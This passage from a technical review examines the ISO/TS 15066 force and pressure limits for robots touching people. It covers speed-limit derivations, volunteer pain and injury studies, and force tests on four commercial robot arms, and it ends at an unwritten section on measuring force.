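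DGUV traces the multiplier of 2 to two older papers, a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and a 2003 paper on limiting forces at crushing points. It came from neither German project. Factors in the literature were at least 2 and usually higher, so the committee chose 2. Doubling still raised the permitted impact force above BGIA's limits, by 33 percent at the chest, 76 percent at the thigh and amounts in between for other regions. Only the limits for the head and face became stricter, since BGIA had allowed impacts of 175 N to the skull and 90 N to the face.

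Of the annex's four kinds of limit (force and pressure, each for clamping and for impact), only the clamping pressures came from systematic tests on volunteers. A robot that decides whether to ask first by comparing a predicted bump with these limits would mostly rely on the other three.

### How contact area decides which limit applies

A contact has to stay under both the force limit and the pressure limit. Behrens and Pliske offer a physiological reason for having two limits. Signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only if their sum exceeds a threshold. A few strong signals can exceed it, as when a corner digs into the skin, and so can many weak ones, as when a broad surface presses on a large area.

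If the load is spread evenly, the two limits allow the same force when the contact area equals the force limit divided by the pressure limit, as in BGIA's example of the clamped hand. This area is 140 ÷ 120 = 1.2 cm² at the breastbone and 140 ÷ 190 = 0.7 cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand. The pressure limit is stricter for smaller areas, and the force limit is stricter for larger ones. The areas are the same for impacts because the multiplier doubles both limits.

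This calculation makes the annex look more permissive than that example. The example's limits allowed 25 N where the edge of a closing drawer caught a finger over 0.5 cm². The annex's limit for the end joint of the non-dominant index finger is 220 N/cm², which allows 110 N over the same area, more than four times as much.

However, the annex limits the peak pressure, and real loads are uneven. The Mainz plunger covered 1.9 cm², so under an even load the fingertip limit of 270 N/cm² would allow 513 N, and the force limit of 140 N would apply first. But the typical volunteer felt pain at 58 N, when the peak pressure under the plunger was already about 185 N/cm². If the peak rises in proportion to the force, it reaches 270 N/cm² at about 85 N. The pressure limit is then stricter than the 140 N that an engineer who assumed an even load would allow. The 110 N for the drawer is probably too high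 for the same reason, since the edge of a drawer is at least as hard and narrow as the plunger.

Enlarging the contact surface raises the permissible force only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. Beyond that point, a larger or softer surface does not allow the robot more force or speed. Zanella and colleagues say that the tabulated forces typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², so that a robot with 2 cm² of contact could move twice as fast. The annex's numbers do not support this. Over 1 cm², the pressure limits would give 120 N at the breastbone and 190 N on the back of the hand, but the force limit is 140 N for both regions.

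### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification converts force limits into speed limits with a simple model of a collision. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v into a body part of mass m_H, which is at rest and free to move. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue, and the model is used to calculate how hard the robot compresses the spring.

The spring is shortest, and the force highest, at the moment when the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Before then the robot is still catching up, and afterwards the two separate. Momentum does not change during the collision, so this shared speed is

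v* = v × m_R / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact, and the spring holds the difference:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v²

Here μ is the reduced mass, a single figure that combines the two masses:

μ = (1/m_R + 1/m_H)⁻¹

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½ μ v² gives the peak force:

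F = v √(μk)

The highest permissible speed is the one at which the peak force just reaches the limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues give the middle form of this formula correctly, but their last form wrongly replaces F_max/√k with the stored energy U, which does not give a speed. The correct replacement is √(2U).

For the robot's effective mass, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load, including the tool:

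m_R = M/2 + m_L

An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg. This is an approximation, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and direction of motion.

Researchers disagree about whether the model is too cautious. ISO/TS 15066 assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part stay together after impact. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* calls this highly conservative, since real bodies also bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so whether the robot and the body part then separate does not affect the peak. The derivation above supports them, because it assumes nothing about what happens after the peak. It does assume that the tissue behaves like a perfect spring, which is only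 roughly true of living tissue.

### A bump to the chest and a bump to the hand

For example, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg might bump into the chest of a person who is free to move back. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), and the transient force limit is 280 N.

μ = (1/10 + 1/40)⁻¹ = 8 kg

v_max = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

That is about half normal walking speed. At this speed, the robot presses 11 mm into the chest and reaches peak force after about 28 milliseconds, well within the half-second limit for transient contact.

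Now suppose the same robot bumps into a free hand. The force limit is again 280 N, but the hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm.

μ = (1/10 + 1/0.6)⁻¹ = 0.57 kg

v_max = 280 / √(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s

The limits allow the robot to hit the hand more than twice as fast as the chest, although the hand is three times as stiff, because the hand is light and moves out of the way. At the allowed speeds, the chest absorbs 1.6 of the robot's 2.0 joules of kinetic energy, while the hand absorbs only about 0.5 of 9.2 joules. When the force on the hand peaks, the robot is still moving at 1.28 m/s and pushing the hand ahead of it. This is harmless only if nothing is behind the hand. A hand lying on a table cannot move away, so the safe speed is far lower.

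For the same 10 kg robot, the formula gives speed limits of about 0.8 m/s for the back, abdomen and pelvis, and 1.1 to 1.3 m/s for the arms and neck. The lower leg has the lowest limit, 0.36 m/s, because the annex assigns it a low force limit, high stiffness and the mass of a whole standing person. The annex also uses this mass, 75 kg, for the thigh. If it used 9.8 kg instead, the thigh's speed limit would rise from 0.66 to 0.88 m/s. The legs of someone sitting on a kitchen chair can swing back more easily than the annex assumes, so the limit may be stricter than necessary for them.

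A lighter robot may move faster, by an amount that depends on the body part it hits. Cutting the robot's effective mass from 10 to 5 kg raises the speed limit for the chest from 0.63 to 0.84 m/s. The limit for the hand rises only from 1.36 to 1.40 m/s, because the reduced mass of the robot and hand is already close to the mass of the hand.

By the same arithmetic, a robot with an effective mass of 100 kg would have to slow to 0.33 m/s near the chest but could hit a free hand at 1.32 m/s. At that speed it would carry 88 joules, as much as a 9 kg weight dropped from one meter, and the hand would absorb only about half a joule. Zanella and colleagues point out that the remaining energy can cause further movement after the first impact, which the speed limit does not cover. A general-purpose robot that checked only the limit for the hand could reach the person's chest at four times the allowed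 speed.

### What changes the speed in practice

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the body part, so the robot must move more slowly when the person is moving towards it. If the robot holds out a mug of tea and the person reaches for it at 0.8 m/s, the robot's hand may approach at no more than 0.56 m/s. If somebody walks chest-first at 1 m/s into a stationary robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the model gives a force of 447 N, which is well over the limit, and no rule about when the robot should ask would prevent the collision.

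A robot's load also affects its speed limit. The formula for the robot's effective mass includes all of the load's mass but only half of the arm's. Picking up a 5 kg box therefore raises the example robot's effective mass from 10 to 15 kg and lowers its speed limit near a person's chest from 0.63 to 0.54 m/s.

The shape of the box has a much larger effect. If a flat side hits the chest, the force limit of 280 N applies. If a corner hits the breastbone over 0.25 cm², the pressure limit of 240 N/cm² allows at most 60 N, and only if the load is even. The speed limit is then 60 ÷ 522 = 0.11 m/s for the loaded robot, about a fifth of the speed for the flat side. Whether the step "carry the box across the room" is acceptable therefore depends on which way the robot turns the box.

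The formula applies only to impacts. When a robot steadies someone's elbow, its hand hardly moves relative to the arm, and the force depends on how firmly the controller makes it grip. An engineer would compare the grip's force and pressure directly with the quasi-static limits for the upper arm and elbow, which are 150 N and 190 to 220 N/cm², although BGIA did not intend its 150 N limit for deliberate contact.

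### Contacts that no force makes acceptable

Some contacts are unacceptable at any force, and Behrens and Elkmann list sharp contact first among them. This rules out the knife in Roberta Nelson Shea's example for Control Design without any measurement. The pressure limits come from tests with a plunger whose edges Muttray and colleagues had rounded to a radius of 2 mm. Such a plunger causes bruises at worst, so the limits don't indicate the pressure at which a blade cuts.

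Behrens and Elkmann also list clamping at high speed, in which the robot drives a body part against something solid. They consider a slow push low-risk if the person can move away. DGUV adds that if designers cannot prevent clamping entirely, they should limit it to the arms and hands. It also considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force-limited robots, because the workpieces' inertia usually pushes the loads over the limits. Many boxes that people would like a household robot to carry are large, angular and heavy.

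The rules are strictest for the head. DGUV tells designers to arrange the workspace so that the robot cannot touch the head, even if someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. If they cannot fully rule out contact, they must minimize and measure it, which is why the annex includes clamping limits for the forehead and face. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

The rule for the neck is less clear. The annex gives the neck a multiplier of 2, so the formula allows a 10 kg robot to hit it at 1.3 m/s, which is faster than the limit for the upper arm. But Behrens and Elkmann say that the specification allows no impacts to the head and neck, and DGUV wants designers to keep both out of the robot's working area. The stricter reading is safer because a blow to the neck can cause serious injury.

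In a factory, engineers can follow these rules by limiting where the arm can go. DGUV suggests directing large motions away from sensitive parts of the body, for example downwards at a workbench, and turning edges away from the worker. A robot in a kitchen has no fixed workspace to limit, and people there sit, bend and crouch. A box carried at a standing adult's chest height is at about the height of a seated person's face, where the annex allows no impact at any speed.

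## New experiments on volunteers, 2015 to 2024

Only the clamping pressures in the 2016 specification came from systematic tests on volunteers. Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF research institute and doctors at the University of Magdeburg measured the force and pressure at which pain begins, in both impacts and clamping. A group at Kyung Hee University in South Korea has run three smaller studies. Pain on the trunk began at much lower forces than the specification allows, but the results for the hands agreed fairly well with the 2016 force limits.

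### Presses and blows in Magdeburg

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues report tests on 112 volunteers in five groups. To test clamping, they used an algometer much like the one in Mainz. An operator turned a hand crank that pushed the probe forward at 1 mm per second until the volunteer signalled the first slight pain.

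To test impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg into a strapped-down part of the volunteer's body at up to 1.25 m/s. After each blow, the experimenter raised the speed by 0.05 m/s, or by 0.01 m/s for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". A blow is over before anyone can react to it, so the pain threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, and the researchers used the midpoint. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles just before the pendulum hit.

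The team measured the pressure limits with a copy of the hard Mainz plunger and the force limits with a foam pad 30 mm across. The pad covers about 7 cm² and spreads the load without marked pressure peaks, so it resembles a padded robot arm more closely than the plunger does.

The doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. That left 28 of the specification's 29 points to test. The team began with the arms and legs and moved on to more delicate places only after confirming that pain started well below the forces that cause injury.

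The experiments produced about 29,000 observations, but each limit is based on far fewer people. About 40 volunteers took part in the foam-pad clamping tests on the trunk and limbs, and about 20 in those on the head. Only 11 took part in the clamping tests with the hard plunger, because the team wanted only a control group for comparison with Mainz. All the volunteers were of working age and had passed a medical examination. Industrial workers were no less sensitive than other people, so the team dropped its early rule that they make up at least 30 percent of each group.

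### Stricter for the trunk, similar for the hand

Behrens and colleagues set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile, as ISO had done for clamping pressure, and assumed a workforce that is 70 percent male. The table compares their force limits with the 2016 limits. The percentages are calculated from their published parameters, using a method explained below.

| Test point | Clamping limit, 2016 (N) | Clamping limit, proposed (N) | Share in pain at the 2016 clamping limit | Impact limit, 2016 (N) | Impact limit, proposed (N) |
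|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 81% | none allowed | 150 |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 40 | 89% | none allowed | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 95% | 280 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 96% | 220 | 90 |
| Upper arm, just above the elbow | 150 | 70 | 98% | 300 | 150 |
| Palm | 140 | 150 | 71% | 280 | 330 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 73% | 280 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 93% | 440 | 200 |
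| Shin | 130 | 150 | 62% | 260 | 260 |

The proposal would slow a robot near the trunk much more than near the hands. Under the specification's speed formula, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may currently hit a free-standing person's chest at up to 0.63 m/s. The proposed limit of 110 N would reduce this to 0.25 m/s. The speed limit for the back of a free hand would fall only from 1.36 to 1.21 m/s.

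The specification allows no impacts to the head, but Behrens and colleagues measured such impacts and propose limits for them. For the same robot, a force of 70 N at the chewing muscle corresponds to a speed of about 0.15 m/s. A robot that carries boxes past seated people could use a speed like this, though it is based on tests with only 20 volunteers.

The new data also test the specification's multiplier of 2 for transient contact. Behrens and colleagues found that with the foam pad, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, and with the plunger, 2.8 times as much pressure. The force ratio is close to 2 on average but ranges from 1.1 to 2.7. The proposed limits imply a ratio of about 1.4 at the breastbone and 2.6 at the fingertip, so doubling the clamping limit sets the impact limit too high for the breastbone and too low for the fingertip. The pressure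 ratio is less certain because its clamping data come from the 11 people in the control group.

ISO has not adopted the proposal. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 repeats the 2016 limits unchanged, as Zanella and colleagues point out.

### Who feels pain at the 2016 limits

A limit is a single number, but pain thresholds vary from person to person. Behrens and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the data for each point on the body, which gives the share of people who have reported pain by the time the force reaches F newtons:

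share in pain = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln F − β) / α))

Here β is the natural logarithm of the force at which half the group feels pain, and α describes how widely people differ. Men and women have different thresholds at many points, so β depends on the share of men in the group. For a group that is 70 percent male, β is β₀ + 0.7 × β₁, where β₀ is the value for women and β₁ is the difference between the sexes.

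For clamping at the breastbone with the foam pad, the published parameters are β₀ = 3.61, β₁ = 0.64 and α = 0.30. This gives β = 3.61 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 4.06, so half the group feels pain by about 58 N. The 2016 limit for the chest is 140 N, and ln 140 = 4.94:

share in pain = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4.94 − 4.06) / 0.30)) = 0.95

About 95 percent of such a group would feel pain before a robot reached the limit. The formula is a simplification because it assigns everyone in a mixed group the same sensitivity, between that of men and that of women. Calculating the shares for men and women separately and then combining them gives 93 percent.

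These percentages show that a robot can stay within the 2016 force limits and still hurt almost everyone it presses on the chest or abdomen. They do not show that the limits are unsafe, because the limits were meant to prevent injury, and a contact can hurt without injuring anyone.

The same applies to a robot that steadies someone's elbow. At a test point 6 to 8 cm above the joint, 98 percent of the group would feel pain at the 150 N limit. The share may be lower for a robot's whole hand, which would probably spread the load more widely than a 3 cm pad, but there would still be little reason to expect a comfortable grip from a robot that asked first only above 150 N.

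The proposed limits also permit pain, because they are set at the 75th percentile, where three quarters of people have reported it. They protect men better than women. According to the curve, 61 percent of men and 93 percent of women feel pain at the proposed limit of 80 N on the breastbone.

An engineer could use the curve to choose a different percentile. To limit pain to one person in ten, the limit would fall to about 30 N at both the breastbone and just above the elbow. That is the weight of a three-kilogram bag, and a robot could hardly steady a stumbling adult with so little force. The estimate is rough because it depends on the few most sensitive people among about 40 volunteers.

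### Pressure readings that disagree

The new studies cast doubt on both the force limits and the pressure limits. The result for the pressure limits was more surprising, because they came from tests on 100 volunteers in Mainz, while the force limits had always been provisional.

The Magdeburg control group took nearly the same test with the same kind of plunger. According to Behrens and Pliske, pain began at similar forces in the two studies, but the peak pressures were much higher in Mainz, especially over soft tissue. Behrens and colleagues found that the 90th percentile pressures from Mainz were nearly three times those from Magdeburg on average, and almost seven times at the abdominal muscle (335 against 49 N/cm²).

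Behrens and colleagues consider the abdominal figure of 335 N/cm² implausible. Soft tissue tends to spread a load evenly, and that pressure over even 1 cm² of the plunger would require 335 N, but the Mainz team recorded 36 N. The Mainz pressures also conflict with the impact data. Behrens and Pliske divided their own impact pressures by the Mainz clamping pressures and got ratios below 1 at most points on the body. That would mean a brief bump hurts at a lower pressure than a long squeeze, which contradicts every other comparison they made.

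The most likely cause is how the two teams processed the readings from the pressure film. The film did not cover the corners of the plunger in either laboratory, so both teams estimated the pressures there. The Magdeburg team then rescaled the pressures so that they added up to the measured force. It began a computer simulation to check its estimates but ran out of money for it, so its peak pressures are also uncertain.

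The Korean studies tend to support the Magdeburg proposal. Park and colleagues used a plunger of the same size on 90 men and 15 points. The title of their paper refers to collisions, but the machine pressed slowly, at 1 mm per second. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* reports tests of all 29 points on 40 men in their twenties. The table gives the 2016 limits, the Magdeburg proposal and the 75th percentiles from the two Korean studies, all in N/cm². For points found on both hands, the 2016 and Korean figures are for the non-dominant hand.

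| Test point | 2016 limit | Magdeburg proposal | 90 Korean men, 2019 | 40 Korean men, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 50 | not tested | 39 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 50 | 91 | 39 |
| Palm | 260 | 60 | 119 | 88 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 170 | 234 | 148 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 70 | 94 | 71 |
| Shin | 220 | 130 | 145 | 87 |

Apart from the back of the hand in the 2019 study, every new figure in the table is below the 2016 limit, often by more than half. The newer studies differ by a factor of two at some points, so the right limit is still uncertain. Behrens and Pliske nevertheless doubted that the Mainz pressures represent people's actual pain thresholds, and in 2019 they strongly recommended replacing those pressures.

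The disagreement matters most for small, hard contacts, such as the edge of a drawer on a finger or the corner of a box against the chest. If the Magdeburg readings are right, a robot that compares its predicted pressure with the 2016 limit may calculate a safety margin two or three times as large as the real one.

### How much pain people will bear

In the 2022 Korean study, researchers also measured how far above pain onset the volunteers were willing to go. Each man pressed a button when the pressure first became painful, and the operator kept increasing the load until the volunteer could no longer bear it or felt he might be injured. The researchers used a small, hard probe to measure pressure and a larger, soft rubber probe to measure force.

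At the breastbone, the 75th percentile was 50 N for the onset of pain and 246 N for the most force the men would bear. The 2016 limit of 140 N is about halfway between. At the abdominal muscle, the two figures were 37 and 149 N, and the limit is 110 N. In all, the limit lies between the two figures for force at 27 of the 29 points and for pressure at all 29. So the specification mostly allows pushes that healthy young men find painful but bearable.

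*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* proposes using bearable pain as the safety criterion, because robots could then work faster at little extra risk. A specialist found that none of the volunteers needed hospital treatment. One or two days later, most still felt some pain at the breastbone and at the base of the neck, but only when someone pressed there. The paper's text reports no skin or vascular reaction of grade 3 or higher, but the captions to two of its example photographs include grade 3 reactions.

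A more basic objection is that these men had agreed to be hurt, knew what was coming and could stop it at any time. The study defines the two levels partly by how a person would react to a robot. They would keep using it after contact at pain onset, but try to avoid it after contact at the maximum. A factory might tolerate that much pain in a rare accident, but someone hurt that much by a household robot would probably switch it off.

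### Why the studies disagree

The third Korean experiment used impacts and left the body free to move, as in a real bump. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They raised the speed in steps from 0.8 m/s to at most 2 m/s. They used two impactors, a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm and a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 mm.

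At the upper arm, the 75th percentile for pain onset was 272 N with the cylinder and 168 N with the wedge, compared with the 2016 impact limit of 300 N and the Magdeburg figure of 115 N. At the thigh, it was 311 N with the cylinder and 255 N with the wedge, compared with a 2016 limit of 440 N and a Magdeburg figure of 204 N. The 2016 upper-arm limit therefore looks nearly right for a broad, smooth robot arm but much too high for a narrow edge. The thigh limit looks too high for both.

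Han and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Magdeburg's mainly to differences in contact conditions. The Magdeburg team strapped the body part in place and hit it with a pad 3 cm across, whereas the Korean volunteers could recoil and the cylinder touched a larger area. The Korean sample was also entirely male. The high starting speed may have contributed, because a test that starts at 0.8 m/s gives little information about people who would have felt pain at 0.4 m/s.

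In a separate study, Behrens and Elkmann filmed two blows that show how much the contact surface matters. One reached 928 N with a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain 3 on a pain scale. The other reached only 292 N, but its peak pressure was 366 N/cm² and the pain rating was 4.

The speed of loading also differed between the clamping studies. In Mainz, the force at most points rose by 5 N per second. In Magdeburg, the plunger advanced by 1 mm per second, so the force rose quickly on hard parts of the body and slowly on soft ones. On the abdomen, the average volunteer felt pain after about 48 seconds, when the plunger had sunk about 48 mm and the force had reached 28 N. At the Mainz rate, the force would have reached 28 N in under six seconds. Behrens and Pliske cite earlier research showing that the rate of loading affects the pain threshold, so the two methods may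 give different thresholds for the same person.

The volunteers also stopped at different levels of pain. In Magdeburg they stopped at slight pain, while Park and colleagues asked theirs for 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. That should have produced higher thresholds and may explain why their pressures mostly exceed those of the other two recent studies. Park and colleagues also found that men under 30 were more sensitive than older men at all 15 points, by up to a third, whereas age had made little difference in Mainz. The 2022 study recruited only men in their twenties, which could have lowered its results further.

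Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. A force limit holds only for contacts similar to the test that produced it. A household robot that predicts a push of 200 N on someone's upper arm therefore also needs to account for whether it will push with its smooth forearm or the rim of a tray.

### Pain or injury

Behrens and colleagues question whether a safety standard should base its limits on pain onset. They expect such limits to make robots slow, and they cite earlier studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load at which pain began. Tripling the proposed impact limit at the breastbone would raise it to 330 N, which would allow the 10 kg robot to move at 0.74 m/s. That is three times as fast as under the pain limit, and faster than the specification allows today.

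This also has support outside the laboratory. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots*, an undated web page, reports that accident insurers, robot makers and companies using the robots agree on a harmless minor injury as the upper limit. They would accept slight swelling or a bruise, but not a graze. This limit is close to the criterion behind the insurers' 2009 table.

However, there is very little good data for setting an injury limit. Behrens and Elkmann describe a pilot study with groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers. The researchers raised the speed of the blows until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than a week between blows. Magnetic resonance imaging revealed injuries that the examiners had missed by eye, so a limit based on visible bruises may be too high.

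Behrens and Elkmann also state, without explanation, that the thresholds for pain are higher than those for injury, which contradicts a threefold safety margin. This may be a wording error on a slide. But both statements come from the same research group, so the contradiction is a reason not to rely heavily on the factor of three.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) ran the best test so far of whether pain limits prevent injury, reported in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*. They note that standards bodies had relied on pain limits for this purpose without anyone having verified that they work. Over several weeks, they struck 22 volunteers at four points on the hand and arm with increasing intensity until bruising or swelling appeared. They then compared the 25th percentile for injury with existing pain limits and found that these gave suitable protection,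 though not at every point.

This is qualified support for pain limits, and it leaves less room for a higher limit than the factor of three suggests. The 25th percentile is a lenient benchmark, because a limit that only just passes the test could still bruise one person in four. The study also did not include the chest, abdomen or head, where the proposed pain limits would slow robots the most.

More recent injury data come from animals. The standard's data on blunt contact do not cover edges or points, so Kirschner, Huber and colleagues ran tests on pig feet in place of human hands, reported in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026). They struck the feet 1,080 times at an angle, at 1 to 2 m/s, with a wedge, an edge and a metal sheet 1.6 mm thick. The blows caused 107 skin cuts and 7 tendon injuries. Glancing blows did less damage than the head-on impacts in an earlier experiment,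 reported in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

Pig tissue lets researchers study cuts that no ethics committee would allow on volunteers. But a dead pig's foot feels no pain and does not bruise as living tissue does, and its skin can be more than twice as thick as the skin on the back of a human hand. The results are useful for deciding which edges a robot should never swing towards a hand, but they cannot show where between pain and injury to set a limit for blunt contact.

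The case for a higher limit is weakest for people unlike the volunteers. Behrens and colleagues accepted nobody over 67 and excluded anyone whose health might have caused complications. The three Korean studies tested only men aged 50 or younger, and the 2022 and 2024 studies excluded people with diabetes or high blood pressure. An 80-year-old with fragile skin who takes blood thinners may bruise at a load that a 25-year-old barely notices. Such a person is also more likely to need a robot's help getting out of a chair, but none of these experiments measured how firmly a robot could safely hold their arm.

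## Applying the limits to real robots: classifying, measuring and controlling contact

An engineer who accepts the 2016 limits still has to work out which limit applies to a contact, how hard the robot will push, and how to keep it from pushing harder. These questions can matter as much as the limits. For a hand that cannot move out of the way, different interpretations of ISO/TS 15066 allow speeds that differ by a factor of eight.

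### A brief blow to a trapped hand

Suppose a robot arm comes down on a hand resting on a table, detects the contact and backs away at once. The hand cannot recoil, but the contact lasts only a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* that the specification does not classify this kind of contact consistently. Its opening definitions depend only on whether the body part can recoil, which would make the contact quasi-static. Its later definitions also require quasi-static contact to last for an extended time and transient contact to be short. Under those definitions, the contact fits neither category, because it is too short to be quasi-static and the hand cannot recoil, as transient contact requires.

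This is a common case, because almost all collaborative robots now stop or retreat when they detect a collision. Kirschner and colleagues quote a white paper from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA that calls contact transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. The usual measuring instruments also classify contact by time, and apply the transient limit to the first spike of force whether or not the body part could have moved.

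The choice affects the speed formula in two ways, through the force limit and through the mass of the body part. A free hand counts as 0.6 kg and moves away when the robot hits it. A hand pressed against a table cannot move, so it behaves like an object of infinite mass. The term 1/m_H in the reduced mass then becomes zero, which leaves only the robot's effective mass:

v_max = F_max / √(m_R × k)

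For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg and the hand's stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m), the square root is √(10 × 75,000) = 866. The table shows what each reading allows.

| How the engineer treats the blow | Mass of the hand | Force limit (N) | Allowed speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient because it is short, with the hand's usual mass | 0.6 kg | 280 | 1.36 |
| Transient because it is short, but with a hand that cannot move | infinite | 280 | 0.32 |
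| Quasi-static because the hand cannot recoil | infinite | 140 | 0.16 |

The highest speed, 1.36 m/s, is clearly too high for a trapped hand. At that speed, the formula for an immovable hand gives a force of almost 1,200 N, more than four times the limit. Trapping makes less difference to the chest, which is already modelled as a 40 kg mass. With the force limit held at 280 N, trapping lowers the allowed speed for the chest only from 0.63 to 0.56 m/s.

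The choice between 140 and 280 N is harder. Kirschner and colleagues argue that the quasi-static limit slows robots unnecessarily when contact is brief, but Zanella and colleagues recommend it wherever the robot might trap somebody. The volunteer tests in Magdeburg offer some evidence, because the researchers strapped each body part down before the pendulum struck it. They proposed impact limits of 250 N for the back of the hand and more than 300 N for the palm, so 280 N looks reasonable for a brief blow to a trapped hand. But they proposed only 110 N for the breastbone, so the tests do not support 280 N for a trapped chest.

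The higher limit also depends on the robot backing away. In the formula, the force on the trapped hand peaks after about 18 milliseconds. If the motors keep pushing after that, the hand is in a sustained squeeze and the 140 N limit applies. An engineer who cannot guarantee the retreat should therefore use 0.16 m/s. A robot can still be useful at that speed, since it would close a drawer that is 40 cm open in 2.5 seconds.

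Kirschner and colleagues suggest separately describing the body part as "constrained" or "unconstrained" and the force as "dynamic" or "quasi-static". ISO has not adopted this proposal. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the distinction between quasi-static and transient contact, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

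### What four robots did

Kirschner and colleagues tested whether the formula keeps real robots within the limits. They drove four commercial arms into a fixed measuring device that imitated a trapped hand, with the transient limit of 280 N as the target. They did not test the speeds for a free hand, about 1.25 to 1.29 m/s, because they expected the forces to exceed the 500 N the device could take.

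The table gives the results for the slower speeds, which were calculated for a hand that cannot move. The robot struck the device at two positions, one 10 to 20 cm closer to the robot's base than the other.

| Robot | Effective mass used (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force closer to the base (N) | Force farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.9 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 5.5 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
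| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.8 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.4 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Five of the eight forces are above 280 N. The formula did worse than this suggests, because the listed speeds are 8 to 10 percent lower than it allows at 280 N. At those speeds it predicts only about 255 N. For the Techman arm, the force closer to the base was two thirds higher than that. (The paper's text puts the UR10e more than 100 N over the prediction as well, but the 316 N in its table does not support this.)

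A likely reason is that the formula treats the robot as an unpowered mass that coasts into the hand. A real arm's motors keep driving it until the controller detects the contact and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the formula for trapped contact. They say a usable model would need the robot's sensitivity to contact, its force thresholds and its braking distances, all of which vary with posture.

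They also tested the back and concluded that the formula greatly overestimates the force there and makes robots needlessly slow, but their figures do not support this. At the back's transient limit of 420 N, the formula allows the Franka arm about 1.02 m/s, but the table lists a test speed of 0.63 m/s. At that speed the formula predicts 260 N, and the device recorded 300 and 237 N. For the KUKA and Techman arms, the formula predicts about 250 N at the listed speeds, but the forces measured closer to the base were 444 and 443 N. If the listed speeds are correct, the formula underestimated the force on the back too.

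### Why half the moving mass is a poor guess

Part of the error comes from the robot's effective mass. The specification estimates this as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, regardless of posture or direction. A real arm's effective mass varies with both, so the same arm can feel light in one direction and immovable in another.

A uniform 6 kg rod hinged at one end shows why. If the tip hits someone sideways, the rod can pivot, and its effective mass is 2 kg. If the tip pushes into someone along the rod's length, the hinge prevents the rod from giving way. The half-mass rule gives 3 kg in both cases. A robot arm is a chain of such rods, and its effective mass changes when its joints bend.

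Engineers can calculate the effective mass for a given posture and direction:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, M describes the inertia of the joints, and J relates the motion of the joints to the motion of the contact point. The denominator is the acceleration of the contact point when someone pushes it with a force of one newton. Dividing the force by this acceleration gives the mass that the person feels.

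Zanella and colleagues compared the half-mass rule with the calculated effective mass in a simulation of a Franka arm, testing 20 directions at each position on a 5 cm grid. Near the chest, the rule allowed on average 57 percent of the speed that the calculated mass allowed. Near a free hand it allowed 90 percent, because the hand's small mass mostly determines the result. The rule is therefore usually too strict, but it is too lenient in postures where the arm's true effective mass is higher than the rule's estimate.

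A better estimate of the mass does not guarantee a better prediction of the force. Kirschner and colleagues calculated the mass of the Franka arm as 2.9 kg, instead of the 5.5 kg given by the half-mass rule, so they raised its speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s. The forces on the trapped hand rose to 413 and 347 N. The half-mass rule's overestimate had partly made up for the formula leaving out the motors, and correcting only the mass removed that compensation.

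The calculation also requires data that many users lack. The researchers found reliable manufacturer's figures for the mass of the moving parts only for the UR10e. For the Techman arm, they had to use the mass of the whole robot. When a robot picks up unfamiliar objects, the mass of its load may also be unknown.

### Measuring the force

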